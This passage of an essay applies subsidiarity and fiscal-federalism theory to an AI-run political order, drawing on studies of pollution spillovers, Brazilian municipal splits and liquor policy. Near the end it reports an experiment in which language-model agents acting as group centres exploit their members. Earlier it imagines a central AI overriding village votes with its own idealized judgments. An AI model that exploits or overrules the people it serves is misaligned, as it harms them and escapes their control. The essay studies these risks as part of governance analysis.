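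The AI would also make billing cheaper, because it could meter what each household draws from or puts into the river and charge for it. That would ease the overfishing Berry describes, since a unit that is funded by charges to its own users doesn't draw on a common tax base. It wouldn't help with services such as clean air, which nobody can withhold from a household that doesn't pay.

Coordination is a more mixed case. Breton thinks its costs depend on trust, personal quarrels and free riding, and that when these costs are low, governments can internalize spillovers by agreement without reassigning powers. An AI could draft the agreements, check the discharge pipes and report honestly to both sides, but it could not by itself stop A from holding out for a better price.

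Other demands would remain, including the demand on citizens' attention. Casella and Frey say that people in Switzerland normally belong to dozens of functional units and help to run them through assemblies, initiatives and referenda. Someone who belonged to thirty and gave each two hours a year would spend sixty hours on them. An AI could summarize the papers or even vote on people's behalf, but if it voted, it would be acting on its own estimate of what they want. This is a serious difficulty in an actual-preference domain. If hardly anyone in the river unit has formed a wish about sludge treatment, there is little actual preference to follow, and whatever the AI substitutes will tend to look like an idealized one. Larger, general-purpose units have the advantage that people might notice what they do.

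Overlapping rules can also conflict. Suppose the river unit forbids B's tannery to wash its waste into the water, and the air unit forbids the tannery to burn it. Each rule may be sensible, and each unit has stayed within its own subject, but together the rules may force the tannery to close, which neither unit voted to do. Which rule should be relaxed depends on how much A's water matters compared with the air C breathes, and better administration doesn't settle that.

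Towns may also gain by trading across issues. Suppose A's dyeworks foul B's water, B's smoke reaches C, and C has spare school places that A wants. A could clean the river for B, B could clean the air for C, and C could take A's pupils, but no two of the towns could arrange a swap on their own. They could use money, but voters may dislike paying a neighbour to stop doing harm. An AI could find such three-way bargains far faster than town clerks. Carrying one out would still require the consent of three single-purpose units, any of which could refuse. A general council of A, B and C could pass the whole package in one vote. It could also have rejected all three of the wasteful projects together.

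### Nesting as a way to settle disputes

The areas that decisions affect do not nest, and cheap administration removes one of the main reasons for treating them as if they did. Designers of an AI-run order could begin with a separate map for each function, then merge units where people can't keep up with them or need to bargain across functions. They could also divide a single function. Breton points out that constitutions assign powers rather than policies, so part of the authority over education, for example, can belong to one level and part to another. A and C could share a language curriculum while each runs its own school buildings.

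Nesting works better for settling disputes. Whoever decides whether the tannery may burn its waste needs authority over both the river unit and the air unit, and therefore over all three towns. Overlapping units need such an authority, or at least a rule of priority that they have all accepted in advance. The nested layers that the AI policy writer Séb Krier proposes are easier to defend as an order of appeal than as a map of who affects whom.

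In an AI-run order, the central AI would presumably have the final say in disputes between units, which gives the designers a reason to limit overlap even if it takes no effort to administer. Five units that share a town can conflict in ten pairings, and thirty units in 435. Most of those pairs will never conflict, since units such as the library board and the fire brigade have little to do with each other. But each conflict that the units can't settle between themselves goes to the AI, which decides it on idealized values unless someone has given it another rule. A nested order puts some decisions in the wrong place, as with the filters, but it may leave more decisions with people.

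## What subsidiarity adds and what it leaves open

If the central AI makes the final decision about who decides what, it needs a rule for when the arguments are nearly balanced. Subsidiarity is the best-known candidate. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, defines it as a rebuttable presumption that a task or legal power stays with the more local unit unless someone can show that a more central one would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively.

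Instead of subsidiarity, countries can use a fixed list of who decides what, or presume in favour of the centre, as a constitution does when it leaves unmentioned powers to the national government. They can also follow the *all-affected principle*, under which everyone a decision affects should take part in making it. Some writers call that subsidiarity too, which causes some of the confusion in the literature.

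### Where the burden of proof lies

Oates's theorem compares the losses under each arrangement and selects the one with the smaller loss, with no presumption or burden of proof. This usually gives the same answer as a presumption would when the facts are clear, but it can give a different one when they are uncertain.

For the two communities with tastes of 6 and 2, a uniform level does better once the spillover exceeds about 0.31. Suppose the evidence makes spillovers of 0.2 and 0.45 equally likely. The loss from local choice is then either 0.8 or 4.05, an average of about 2.4, and the loss from a uniform level is either 2.56 or 1.21, an average of about 1.9. Someone who only wanted to minimize expected losses would centralize the decision. But if the presumption for local choice gives way only when central choice is more likely than not to be better, the decision stays local, because the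 odds are even.

The presumption lowers expected welfare by about half a unit here, so it needs a separate defence. One defence could be that central authorities seldom give powers back, so a mistaken transfer lasts longer than a mistaken delay. Yudkowsky's view that a collective process can always release matters to individuals later counts against this defence.

The strength of the presumption matters as much as its direction. If moving a decision to a higher level required near-certainty, almost nothing would move. If any small gain were enough, the presumption would settle only exact ties. The presumption also matters less as the centre gets better information. An AI that could measure whether the spillover was 0.2 or 0.45 would not need a burden of proof to settle the question.

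### Three texts

Johannes Althusius, whose *Politica* appeared in 1603, had practical reasons for opposing interference by higher authorities. He was syndic, a leading official, of Emden, a Calvinist city in a Lutheran province of a Catholic empire. *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* (Da Silva, 2025) recounts his argument that families, guilds, cities and provinces each meet some of their members' needs and require a sphere of authority to do so. In his view, a higher body may enter that sphere only when those needs make it necessary, and it must publicly justify doing so.

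Pope Pius XI gave the principle its modern name in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical, or formal papal letter on doctrine. He feared that as guilds and similar associations disappeared, only individuals and the state would be left. He calls it a grave evil to hand to a higher association "what lesser and subordinate organisations can do" (quoted in Drew and Grant, *Subsidiarity: More Than a Principle of Decentralization*). Taken literally, this means that a smaller body should keep any job it can do, even if a larger one might do it better.

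Subsidiarity entered European law with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act in areas where it lacks exclusive power only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the action's objectives at national, regional or local level, and the Union can achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects. National parliaments help check that proposals meet both conditions.

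Suppose every member state runs an adequate register of organ donors, but a single European register would match more patients. A comparison of results favours the single register. Under Article 5(3) the states would keep their own, because they already do the job sufficiently. But a lawyer for the Union could describe the objective as matching donors with patients across the continent, which no state can do alone. The proposal would then pass both tests.

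Follesdal concludes that subsidiarity yields specific answers only once someone has fixed the ultimate objectives. Whoever sets those objectives therefore has much of the power. Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, finds a related contradiction. The principle appeals to local bodies' ability to decide for themselves but relies on a supposedly neutral test to determine when they may, so the reasoning is circular.

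This is a serious problem for an actual-preference domain. Suppose the central AI defines the objective for village lighting as what the villagers would want on reflection. If they vote to switch off the lamps at midnight, they fail the first test, and the AI passes the second because it can achieve the objective better. The AI would then overrule the village while following the wording of Article 5(3). To protect the vote, the designers would have to specify that objectives inside the domain come from what people actually want.

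### Keeping out and helping

Subsidiarity can bar a higher authority from acting unnecessarily, which E-International Relations calls *negative subsidiarity*. It can also oblige that authority to act when smaller units cannot achieve certain ends on their own, which the same source calls *positive subsidiarity*.

The duty to help is much older than the European treaties. Follesdal describes how the Confucian philosopher Mencius assigned responsibility for people who could not support themselves first to the family, then to the community, and only then to the ruler. The ruler was not to tax people so heavily that they could no longer do their part, and had to keep granaries as a last resort. In the Catholic tradition, the word "subsidiarity" suggests help. Drew and Grant report that most writers derive it from *subsidium*, the Latin for reserve troops in a Roman army. They follow the Catholic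 thinker Johannes Messner in holding that the help should be temporary and designed to become unnecessary as soon as possible.

How the central AI helps a village matters. If the village's only water engineer retires, the AI could train a successor and withdraw, or it could run the waterworks itself from then on. A human ministry has some reason to withdraw, since its engineers cost money and other villages need them. An AI that could run ten thousand waterworks at almost no cost would have no such reason, and the villagers might want it to stay. Its designers would therefore probably have to write the withdrawal into its instructions and decide what happens if the village objects.

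Follesdal also distinguishes versions of the principle by what they protect. *Immunity-protecting* versions shield the local unit from interference. *Person-promoting* versions support the unit's authority only insofar as it serves the individuals in it. He finds the first kind less convincing because it protects people from outside domination but does not check how local authorities treat them or address unfairness between rich and poor units. The second kind avoids these objections, but he concedes that it gives local authority weaker support. That support could be very weak under a central AI. If a village council keeps its powers only while it serves the villagers' interests, and the AI measures those interests by idealized values, the council will often lose its powers.

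### Who decides about a child's schooling

People who agree on the presumption in favor of local decisions may hold it for incompatible reasons. Some hold it on grounds of effectiveness, because the local unit usually achieves the objectives well enough, or better. Oates read subsidiarity this way when he defined it as assigning policy to the lowest level of government with the capacity to achieve the objectives. Others hold it on grounds of self-determination, because a group with its own culture or way of life has a claim to run its own affairs, even if someone else would run them better.

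The Catholic justification for subsidiarity is different again. Golemboski (2015), in *Federalism and the Catholic Principle of Subsidiarity*, argues that writers on federalism have cut the principle off from its theological foundations and so obscured what it assumes about society and the role of associations. In a passage quoted by Drew and Grant, he says that some powers "properly belong to various actors in society, prior to and apart from the consequences". These actors include families, churches and trade unions as well as towns and provinces. Drew and Grant think that assigning functions properly has good results, but the principle's justification doesn't depend on those results. They therefore object to Oates's remark that his own reading of subsidiarity has its roots in Catholic social philosophy.

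Suppose a couple teaches their ten-year-old daughter at home, in the language of a minority scattered over several provinces. She is learning adequately, but the national school would teach her more mathematics, and the minority's own schools would teach her more of its literature.

| Ground | Who decides where she learns | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The national authority, if its schools do better on the agreed subjects | New evidence about results |
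| Self-determination | The minority, through its school board | Evidence that the language would survive without control of schooling |
| Functions that properly belong to the family | Her parents | The parents becoming unable to teach her |

The minority's claim competes with the parents' claim as well as the state's, so an argument that protects a group from the centre may not protect its members. Asking which unit is local doesn't help either, because the minority is spread across more than one province.

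Barber, in *The Limits of Subsidiarity*, would let families choose how to educate their children, but not whether to. He bases subsidiarity on democracy, as a rule for drawing units so that people can take part in the decisions that will affect them, and he would apply it only to public bodies. He estimates that a person can engage with about three or four democratic units, far fewer than the dozens Casella and Frey report from Switzerland. He rejects the Catholic claim that families are natural and states artificial, because law and custom partly shape both. He also thinks private groups suffer from a kind of moral myopia. Parents care more for their own children than for other people's, and he considers this defensible only because a state looks after the children who lose out.

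If the central AI can teach any child better than any parent or school can, effectiveness favors the AI in every case of this kind, and the presumption for the local unit gives way. The other two grounds would still reserve some decisions for the local unit. But the Catholic one rests on *natural law*, the view that reason can discover proper ends for human beings, which many people reject. Designers who wanted its conclusion without its premises would need another argument. Drew and Grant report one that may persuade more people, that working together has value apart from what it produces. A village choir can be worth having even if the AI sings better, and perhaps the same is true of a village school board.

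### Da Silva's argument

Da Silva (2023), in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, doubts that subsidiarity can assign powers at all, however it is justified. He starts by separating two questions that people often run together: which groups are fit to hold some authority, and which of them should hold a particular power. A province and a city may each have a good claim to control language policy because each has a distinct culture. Some other principle is needed to choose between them, and Da Silva argues that subsidiarity can't provide it.

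1. A principle for allocating power should give concrete and intuitively acceptable guidance on who decides what, and should explain at least a few of the divisions that real countries have made.
2. A principle counts as subsidiarity only if it presumes in favour of the closest level.
3. "Closest" and "most affected" often fail to pick out a single unit. Suppose a province owns a park inside a city and most of its visitors come from the suburbs. Subsidiarity alone can't settle who should decide whether to close it during an epidemic.
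4. Where the terms do pick out a unit, the answer is often hard to accept. Cities tend to have more crime, so criminal law arguably affects city-dwellers most, but few people would presume that cities should control it.
5. Advocates can improve the guidance by appealing to the reasons behind the presumption, such as local knowledge, democratic influence or the protection of a culture. Those reasons then do all the work, and sometimes they favour the larger unit.

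So no version of the principle guides decisions well while still needing the presumption. Da Silva allows that the principle works somewhat better for single issues, such as where to put a testing centre this month, than for whole subjects, such as public health, but constitutions mostly divide powers by subject.

Da Silva supports this with Canadian cases, some stronger than others. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a federal law on greenhouse gas pricing, although everyone agreed that the provinces could have set their own standards and several had chosen not to. Da Silva takes this as a sign that any presumption for the provinces is very weak. But greenhouse gases spill over every border, and under its own test the court considers whether one province's failure would have grave consequences outside it, so even a sensible presumption might well have given way. The court's ruling,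 also in 2021, that a province could redraw Toronto's electoral districts in the middle of a city election supports him better, because it is hard to see what spillover required that. Even so, Canada's constitution contains no principle of subsidiarity, so the cases tell us more about Canadian law than about the principle.

A principle for an AI-run order also has less need to explain existing arrangements. Most federations give cities no constitutional powers, but a defender of subsidiarity can reply that most federations are wrong. The problems with "closest" and "most affected" still apply. As with the three towns, a presumption for the smaller unit can't settle whether the river unit or the air unit should decide.

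### What can be said for a presumption

Trevor Latimer, a political theorist, attacks the presumption itself. In Front Porch Republic's *Small Isn't Beautiful?* (2024), he discusses his book against *localism*, the view that we should give priority to deciding and acting locally. A review in America Magazine quotes him as saying that localism's drawbacks are "endemic" and that it "fails to work in most cases". His earlier article, *Against Subsidiarity* (2018), finds that none of the usual arguments from efficiency, democracy and liberty establishes a general presumption for the local. One of these arguments is that strong local governments protect people from a tyrannical centre. Latimer thinks other arrangements might protect them better, and a town council would indeed offer little protection against a central AI with final power.

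Even if Latimer's case succeeds, it doesn't establish a presumption for the centre. Da Silva, who agrees with much of it, says the same considerations probably defeat that presumption too. Without either presumption, each case has to be weighed on its merits. An AI-run order differs from a human federation here, because if the central AI does the weighing, it chooses who decides in every case, whereas a presumption would limit its discretion.

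That is also the best answer to Da Silva's charge that subsidiarity is redundant. A presumption can rest entirely on other values and still change outcomes. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a terrible mistake, and the presumption still decides trials in which the evidence is thin. A presumption is especially useful when the judge may lean to one side, as a central AI might if its training had made it too confident about what people would want on reflection. This argument supports some presumption against the AI, but it doesn't establish which of several smaller units should benefit.

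Other defenders claim less for subsidiarity. Follesdal gives the principle "two cheers" in a later article, which Da Silva and Weinstock summarize in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*. He thinks it can push officials to justify their use of power more publicly and rigorously, but can also hide the values that drive a decision. Jacob Levy similarly thinks that it fails as a decision rule for institutions but may be a useful language for criticizing them. He adds that subsidiarity calls for continual judgment about which level suits which question, while constitutions fix the answer for decades. An AI could reassess daily which level should decide each question, which would fit the principle better than any constitution does but give communities less to rely on.

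Colin Rowe, whose article Da Silva and Weinstock also summarize, would replace subsidiarity, and he finds fiscal federalism no better as a general guide. He argues that a group has a valid claim to a power only if it needs that power to meet specified needs and its members share an active, collective understanding of the subject. The second condition would probably deny the river unit its authority over sludge treatment. It might suit actual-preference domains quite well, because it would confine them to matters on which people have actual preferences. But it would also let a community lose a power because its members lost interest during a few quiet years, which may be too harsh.

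### Power that is not a state's

In his 2025 article, Da Silva argues for keeping subsidiarity but says it works better between states and the groups that stand between the state and the individual, such as churches, unions and universities, than between levels of government. Someone applying it would first establish that a group has a valid claim to authority and how far that claim extends. If the group can serve the purpose that justifies its claim, others should presumptively stay out, and anyone who wants to interfere must justify doing so. Outside considerations may still override this presumption. He acknowledges that this leaves open which purposes count, but thinks long-standing groups offer a reasonable starting list. The same burden could apply to any power that claims authority over everything, and he mentions empires as well as states.

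Pope Leo XIV applies subsidiarity to technology companies in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He first restates the traditional doctrine that higher authorities should protect and coordinate the work of individuals, families, local communities and intermediary organizations, and should not supplant them. He then argues that the highest level in the digital world is now the large economic and technological actors that hold "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life", rather than the state. Companies and platforms set the terms of access, the rules of visibility, the ways people can interact and their economic opportunities. A platform that changes how it ranks local news can close a town's newspaper without a vote by anyone in the town.

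This reverses the state's usual role in arguments about subsidiarity. In 1931 Pius XI worried about a state that absorbed everything below it. Leo XIV instead calls on states and transnational institutions to set fair rules for the companies, so that schools, universities, religious bodies and local communities have a say in decisions about jobs, services and data. He asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to seek redress.

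Most of these demands would give people a voice in the companies' decisions but not the power to make them. They resemble Latimer's proposal, in a second article from 2018, to reinterpret subsidiarity as a right of inclusion, under which people who lack a voice can make formal claims to be heard. A central AI could grant this right, publish its reasoning and hear every objection without creating an actual-preference domain, because it could still decide each matter on idealized values.

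In one passage, Leo XIV goes further and writes that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people involved, so that nobody presents them with decisions already taken. This would count against a central AI even if it followed their actual preferences perfectly. Suppose it correctly predicts that the village will vote to switch off the lamps after midnight, and does so without holding the vote. The villagers get the outcome they would have chosen, but they had no part in the decision.

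## Evidence from governments that moved the line

Subsidiarity's presumption matters most where nobody knows which level would do better. Evidence now exists for some functions, because economists have measured what happened after governments moved powers between levels or redrew their borders. Economists have also simulated changes that no government had made.

### Smoke from power plants

In the worked example, local choice caused losses because it ignored outsiders, and the uniform level caused losses because it ignored local differences. Banzhaf and Chupp (2010) estimated both losses for sulphur dioxide from American power plants in *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*. They believe they were the first to do so for any major policy. They combined a model of the electricity market, which estimated each state's cost of cutting emissions, with a model of winds and health, which estimated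 the harm from a ton emitted in each state.

In the simulation, plants pay a price for each ton of sulphur they emit, so they remove it when removal costs less than the price. Banzhaf and Chupp set the price in three ways for 45 states.

| Policy | What the price reflects | Net benefit per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | All the harm from that state's smoke, wherever it falls | $59.7 billion | None |
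| Each state decides | Only the harm inside the state | $40.9 billion | 31.5% |
| One federal price | Average harm, weighted toward large polluters | $59.6 billion | 0.2% |

The gap was even wider for nitrogen oxides, with a loss of 76.2 percent under state control and 2.3 percent under a uniform price. The sulphur percentages come from the working paper. The published version, *Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2012), presents the same theory, but its abstract gives no percentages.

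State control does badly because, on average, only 16 percent of the harm from a ton of sulphur falls in the state that emits it. A ton from West Virginia does $3,692 of harm, of which $102 falls inside the state. Acting alone, West Virginia would remove about a sixth of the sulphur it should, and by these figures this accounts for almost a quarter of the national loss. California is the main exception. Because it is large and few people live downwind in Nevada, four-fifths of the harm from its emissions falls inside the state, so the policy it would choose alone is nearly ideal.

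The uniform federal price works surprisingly well, even though it differs from the actual harm by $1,092 a ton on average. The price is $3,912 a ton, while the harm ranges from $1,091 in Maine to $6,199 in California. These errors hardly change what plants do, because the cost of removing another ton starts low and then rises very steeply. If a hypothetical plant can remove 90 tons for $500 each and the last 10 for $20,000 each, any price between those two figures makes it remove exactly 90 tons. The federal price therefore leads it to remove the right amount whether a ton does as much harm as in Maine or as much as in California. A state that counted only $300 of harm per ton would set a price below $500, and the plant would remove nothing.

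In the earlier two-community model, marginal cost rose in a straight line, so an error did the same damage in either direction. When marginal cost steepens, as it does here, a price that is too low does more damage than one that is too high by the same amount, and states acting alone always set it too low. Banzhaf and Chupp suggest resolving ties in favour of the higher pollution price. The higher price is usually the central one, so for this kind of good their rule favours central control in a tie, whereas subsidiarity favours local control. Where marginal cost flattens out instead, local control has the advantage.

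Ten states, including West Virginia, would still do better under state control than under the uniform price, because the uniform price would make them pay for clean air that people elsewhere breathe. So the state that causes the largest loss has good reason to defend its right to decide, like the community that lost out under the uniform level in the worked example.

In the simulation, each state serves its own residents perfectly and the federal government finds the best possible single price. Real governments at both levels do worse. In the years before the working paper, sulphur permits traded for between $100 and $1,600 a ton, and Banzhaf and Chupp concede that Washington had adopted nothing like their policy in the forty years since the first Clean Air Act. The 0.2 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well the actual federal government has done. It may be a better guide to how well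 a central AI would do, since one could probably come closer to the right price.

A uniform price is also less restrictive than the uniform level in Oates's theorem, because it lets a state with cheap options clean up more than its neighbour. A good result for one price therefore doesn't justify making every state cut the same amount.

### What happens near a border

The simulation assumes that states ignore outsiders completely. Rivers can be used to test this assumption because their water flows in only one direction.

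Brazil went from 3,991 counties in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000, so borders moved while water-quality stations stayed in place. In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) used 5,989 sets of readings from 372 pairs of stations, taken between 1990 and 2007. They measured organic pollution, such as sewage, by the oxygen it uses up as it breaks down. Pollution is 1.5 to 3 percent higher for every kilometre closer a station is to the point where the river leaves the county, and it rises fastest just before the border. Each additional border between two stations raises pollution by 3 percent.

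Brazilian counties can fine polluters and decide where people may build, so they have some control over river pollution. A settlement at the upstream end of a county pollutes the water for the county's own voters all the way down the river, while most of the people harmed by one at the downstream edge vote somewhere else. Counties therefore have less reason to restrict settlement downstream. Satellite images support this explanation, because lights at night grew more along the downstream stretches.

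But counties don't split at random, and a fast-growing place might both split and pollute more. So Lipscomb and Mobarak also compared places that had all split, where the border ended up much closer to the station in some and only slightly closer in others. They allowed for separate trends on each stretch of river and found no similar pattern in the years before the splits. These checks address most of the concern. The evidence is weaker for their prediction that the rise in pollution should stop just past the border.

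The border effects were smaller where counties could cooperate more easily, for example through a committee for the whole river basin. In the theoretical model, the sharp pattern at the border almost disappears once the upstream county gives its downstream neighbours half the weight it gives its own residents. If that is roughly right, a modest payment or a working committee might remove much of the incentive to push pollution toward the border without taking powers away from the county.

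Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, studied US states that had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government. Comparing readings at the same locations, she estimated that free riding lowered water quality downstream of these states by 4 percent, at a cost of about $17 million a year. That is roughly a thousandth of the loss that Banzhaf and Chupp attribute to state control of sulphur.

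Much of the difference must come from the pollutants, since sulphur reaches far more people and contributes to many deaths. But the states Sigman studied were also enforcing rules set largely by the federal government, while the simulated states set their own policy. A central minimum may limit free riding even when states enforce it. This would also fit a study by John List and Shelby Gerking, which found no sign that President Reagan's transfer of responsibilities to the states increased total air pollution. Banzhaf and Chupp suggest instead that federal rules may already have been so lax that states had no interest in weakening them.

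Levels of government also divide decisions less cleanly in practice than in the models. According to *Downwind and Out*, a working paper on where American power plants are built, state and local governments decide where to put air monitors and which plants get permits, even though the air standards are national. Choosing where to measure the air gives these governments some control over whether they meet the standards.

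In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec compared American metropolitan areas with different numbers of local governments. Areas with more governments had dirtier air and higher concentrations of the pollutants most closely linked to cancer. The extra pollution lowered house prices by at least 3 percent. These areas also had more jobs in power generation and chemical manufacturing, which explains much of the difference in air quality.

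Simply comparing air quality with the number of governments could mislead, because industry might have affected both the air and where borders were drawn. Hatfield and Kosec therefore used only the differences in the number of governments that the natural landscape predicts. This works if the landscape affects air quality only through the number of governments, which is debatable because hills can also trap smog.

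Their comparison with drinking water makes the result more convincing. Drinking water quality did not vary with the number of governments, as one would expect if the problem with air is that pollution crosses borders. For drinking water, central uniformity causes the larger loss. Banzhaf and Chupp cite work by Terry Dinan, Maureen Cropper and Paul Portney, who found that uniform federal standards could cost some households up to $774 a year. Small waterworks have few customers to share the cost of treatment, and hardly anyone outside the town benefits from it. Someone dividing powers in a metropolitan area could therefore let each town manage its drinking water and have a larger unit regulate air pollution.

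### What Brazil's new municipalities gained

The municipal splits that polluted Brazil's rivers also improved local services. Dahis and Szerman (2026), in *Decentralizing Development*, studied municipalities (which Lipscomb and Mobarak call counties) that split before a constitutional amendment largely stopped the practice in 1996. Districts that wanted to leave tended to be poorer and to feel neglected, so comparing them with all other places would be misleading. Dahis and Szerman therefore used "almost split" municipalities as the comparison group. They found these by searching the archives of 11 states for requests that had failed, often because of a veto or because the amendment came first.

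After a split, spending on buildings and equipment rose by 27 percent and the number of municipal jobs by about 16 percent. The share of people with rubbish collection rose by 4.4 percentage points and the share with sewage access by one point. Younger children, who spent more of their school years under the new governments, gained most, with attendance rising by 2 to 5 points and literacy by up to 4. The number of private-sector jobs did not change significantly.

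The gains went mainly to the districts that had asked to leave. Fifteen years later their lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity, were about 40 percent brighter, while lights in the districts that kept the old town hall were 6 percent brighter. There was no significant change in districts that neither asked to leave nor held the town hall.

Part of this came from extra revenue, which rose by 15 percent after a split because Brazil's formula for federal transfers favours small municipalities. When Dahis and Szerman held revenue constant, smaller gains remained, concentrated in services that municipalities control by themselves and in districts far from the old town hall. New municipalities also frequently elected mayors from a different party than the parent municipality's, which suggests that their voters had wanted something different. This is fairly good evidence that local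 choice fits policy to local wants, although some of the gains could have come from residents being better able to supervise a nearby town hall.

The extra transfers came from a fixed pool, so municipalities that didn't split lost an average of 13.7 percent of their share. Dahis and Szerman found no measurable harm to these municipalities' jobs, businesses or night lights, but those measures might not reflect a dirtier river. Night lights are also an awkward measure because a new settlement on the riverbank just above a border counts as growth in their study, while the river pollution study treats it as the probable source of the pollution.

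The two studies are compatible, since the same new government can run better schools for its own children and let more sewage reach its neighbours. Nobody has put the two effects on a common scale, so it is unclear whether the splits were good for Brazil overall. The studies suggest that whether a district should govern itself is too broad a question. A new municipality could have full control of its schools and rubbish, while towns downstream get a say over what it builds near the border where its rivers flow out, or the central government charges it for the pollution it sends them.

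Brazil's experience may not apply everywhere. The average municipality in 1988 covered more than 2,000 square kilometres, far more than comparable units in Italy or India, so Brazil had unusual room to bring government closer to residents. Dahis and Szerman also caution that they couldn't assess longer-term risks such as corruption.

### Leaving liquor to the counties

All of these studies cover what happens after a power moves. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee (2002), in *Endogenous Policy Decentralization*, asked instead whether governments decentralize powers where tastes differ most, as Oates's theorem implies they should.

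When national Prohibition ended in December 1933, each American state had to decide whether shops could sell bottled spirits. Some set one rule for the whole state, while others (20 at first, eventually 34) let counties or towns choose. Communities held 5,140 votes on the question between 1934 and 1939 alone. Local rules kept changing as tastes did. Between 1940 and 1970, the share of North Carolinians living where such sales were illegal fell from 73.5 to 11 percent, while in Arkansas it rose from 14.6 to 39.3 percent.

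Nobody can see what a county would have chosen in a state that didn't let it choose. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee therefore used the counties that could choose to work out how religion, income and other characteristics predicted the decision. Counties with many Baptists and Methodists tended to be dry, for example, and Catholic ones wet. The researchers used these patterns to estimate tastes in all of the roughly 3,100 counties. As a check, they predicted what counties would do in five states that later switched to local choice, and were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for guessing "dry" every time.

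States with more divided tastes were much more likely to let localities decide. In an average state, a one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of the minority counties' preferences raised the probability of local choice by about 56 percentage points. Whether the state as a whole leaned wet or dry made no significant difference.

This shows that legislatures acted roughly as the theorem recommends, but not that people were better off as a result. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee propose bargaining, rather than benevolence, as the explanation. In their model, legislators from minority districts secure local choice by trading votes or favours, and succeed when their voters care enough to make the trade worthwhile. Minorities under a central AI would have no votes to trade, so its designers couldn't rely on the same process to produce local choice where tastes differ.

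The model also leaves out what Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee call moral externalities. A Baptist who thinks drinking is a sin may object to a liquor shop three counties away, even if its customers never drive drunk near her. If such objections count as spillovers, the case for local choice on liquor is much weaker.

Arnold and Sieg (2023), in *The Decentralization of Liquor Policies in Texas during the Post-Prohibition Era*, come closer to measuring whether people benefited. They used votes in the state legislature to estimate what Texans wanted. They found large differences in attitudes and significant spillovers, but their model still predicts notable gains from local choice. This resembles the two communities at a spillover of 0.2, where the effects crossed the border but the difference in tastes mattered more.

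The evidence thus favors different levels of government for liquor and sulphur, even though both have spillovers. Millimet (2014), who surveys the evidence on pollution in *Environmental Federalism*, thinks that even environmental policy probably has no single right level, because the answer may differ between air and water, or between setting a standard and enforcing it. He also warns that showing local control to be inefficient doesn't show that central control would be better. The studies support assuming that large spillovers and real local fit are both common, and weighing them separately for each function. An AI-run order that assigned whole communities to one level or another would lose most of the benefit of these governments' experience.

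### Thirty language models choose their centres

None of the evidence from governments involves AI, but *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, October 2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents decide whether to govern themselves or hand control to a *centre*, another agent that leads a group. The experiment is relevant to an assumption in most of the theory, that whoever runs a unit serves its members.

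Each simulation had 30 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, a small model. An agent on its own loses 1 per round. Members of a group split a single loss of 1 equally, but everyone except the centre also loses 0.6 per round from giving up control. In a group of two, a member who gives up control loses 1.1 per round, which is worse than staying alone. In a group of three, that loss falls to about 0.93, so joining is better.

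The centre can also take 0.4 per round from any member it chooses. Members are locked in for five rounds at a time. Any member the centre has exploited must then leave, and the remaining members each bear a larger share of the cost. If nobody replaces the member who leaves, exploiting one member in a group of seven gains the centre about 1.96 over the five rounds but loses it about 2.26 later through higher shares. In a group of eight, the later loss falls to about 1.70, so the centre gains overall from exploiting a member. With these numbers, groups of three to seven are large enough to be worth joining and small enough for the threat of leaving to restrain the centre.

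Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of 20 periods each. Half began with a single group of 30 and half with 30 independent agents.

| Starting point | Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | Share of member-rounds with exploitation, after the first period | Centres' share of the gains from grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 30 | 55 of 100 | 52.9% | 104.4% |
| 30 independent agents | 62 of 100 | 42.2% | 91.9% |

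Several groups coexisted at some point in every simulation, but they didn't last. Groups grew, some to 14 members, then their centres exploited members, members left, and new groups formed. When the agents started in one group, the centres took more than the whole gain from grouping, so ordinary members ended up worse off than if they had been independent.

Leaving was a weak threat because centres could find replacements, including former members who had regained the option to return. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also showed the centres' situations to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8 percent of them, and Luna in 31.8 percent. In cases where only Sol chose to exploit, it mostly wrote that other agents would fill the gap, while Luna focused on the higher costs to come. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices. The two models were almost equally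 willing to become centres, so an agent's willingness to lead was a poor guide to how it would treat its members.

The experiment can't test Oates's theorem, because the agents have no differing tastes for public goods and no group's decisions spill over onto another. It also leaves out most of what restrains human officials. The agents have no courts or elections, and they can't see how a centre has treated anyone else, whereas townspeople usually hear about a corrupt mayor. The population is also small and rather uniform, with thirty copies of one model in five pairs of runs.

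The limit of seven members also depends on the numbers that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose. If a centre could take only 0.04 per round instead of 0.4, the same formula would allow groups of up to 22, and they note that audits or legal penalties could keep still larger groups honest. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how large a city or country should be.

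## When the centre knows what every community wants

The decentralization theorem's case for local choice depends on the uniformity assumption, that a centre must provide the same level of each service everywhere. That assumption looks doubtful for an AI that can tell communities apart.

### Why centres treat places alike

Under Oates's definition, given in a 1972 footnote that Breton quotes, a central government that gives each community what it would have chosen is equivalent to a federal system with a separate decision-making unit for each jurisdiction. A village would count as governing its own lighting whenever a distant ministry happened to match the villagers' tastes, even if no villager had any say. The definition is of little use in an AI-run order, where the dispute is about who decides.

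Breton treats uniformity as an empirical claim and finds many exceptions. No national government clears snow from towns where none falls. Canada's federal government pursues different fishing policies on its two coasts, and French prefects adapt national policies to local conditions. A uniform policy also doesn't prove that the centre had no choice. Canada bans capital punishment everywhere while American states differ, but that may be because Canadians want one rule.

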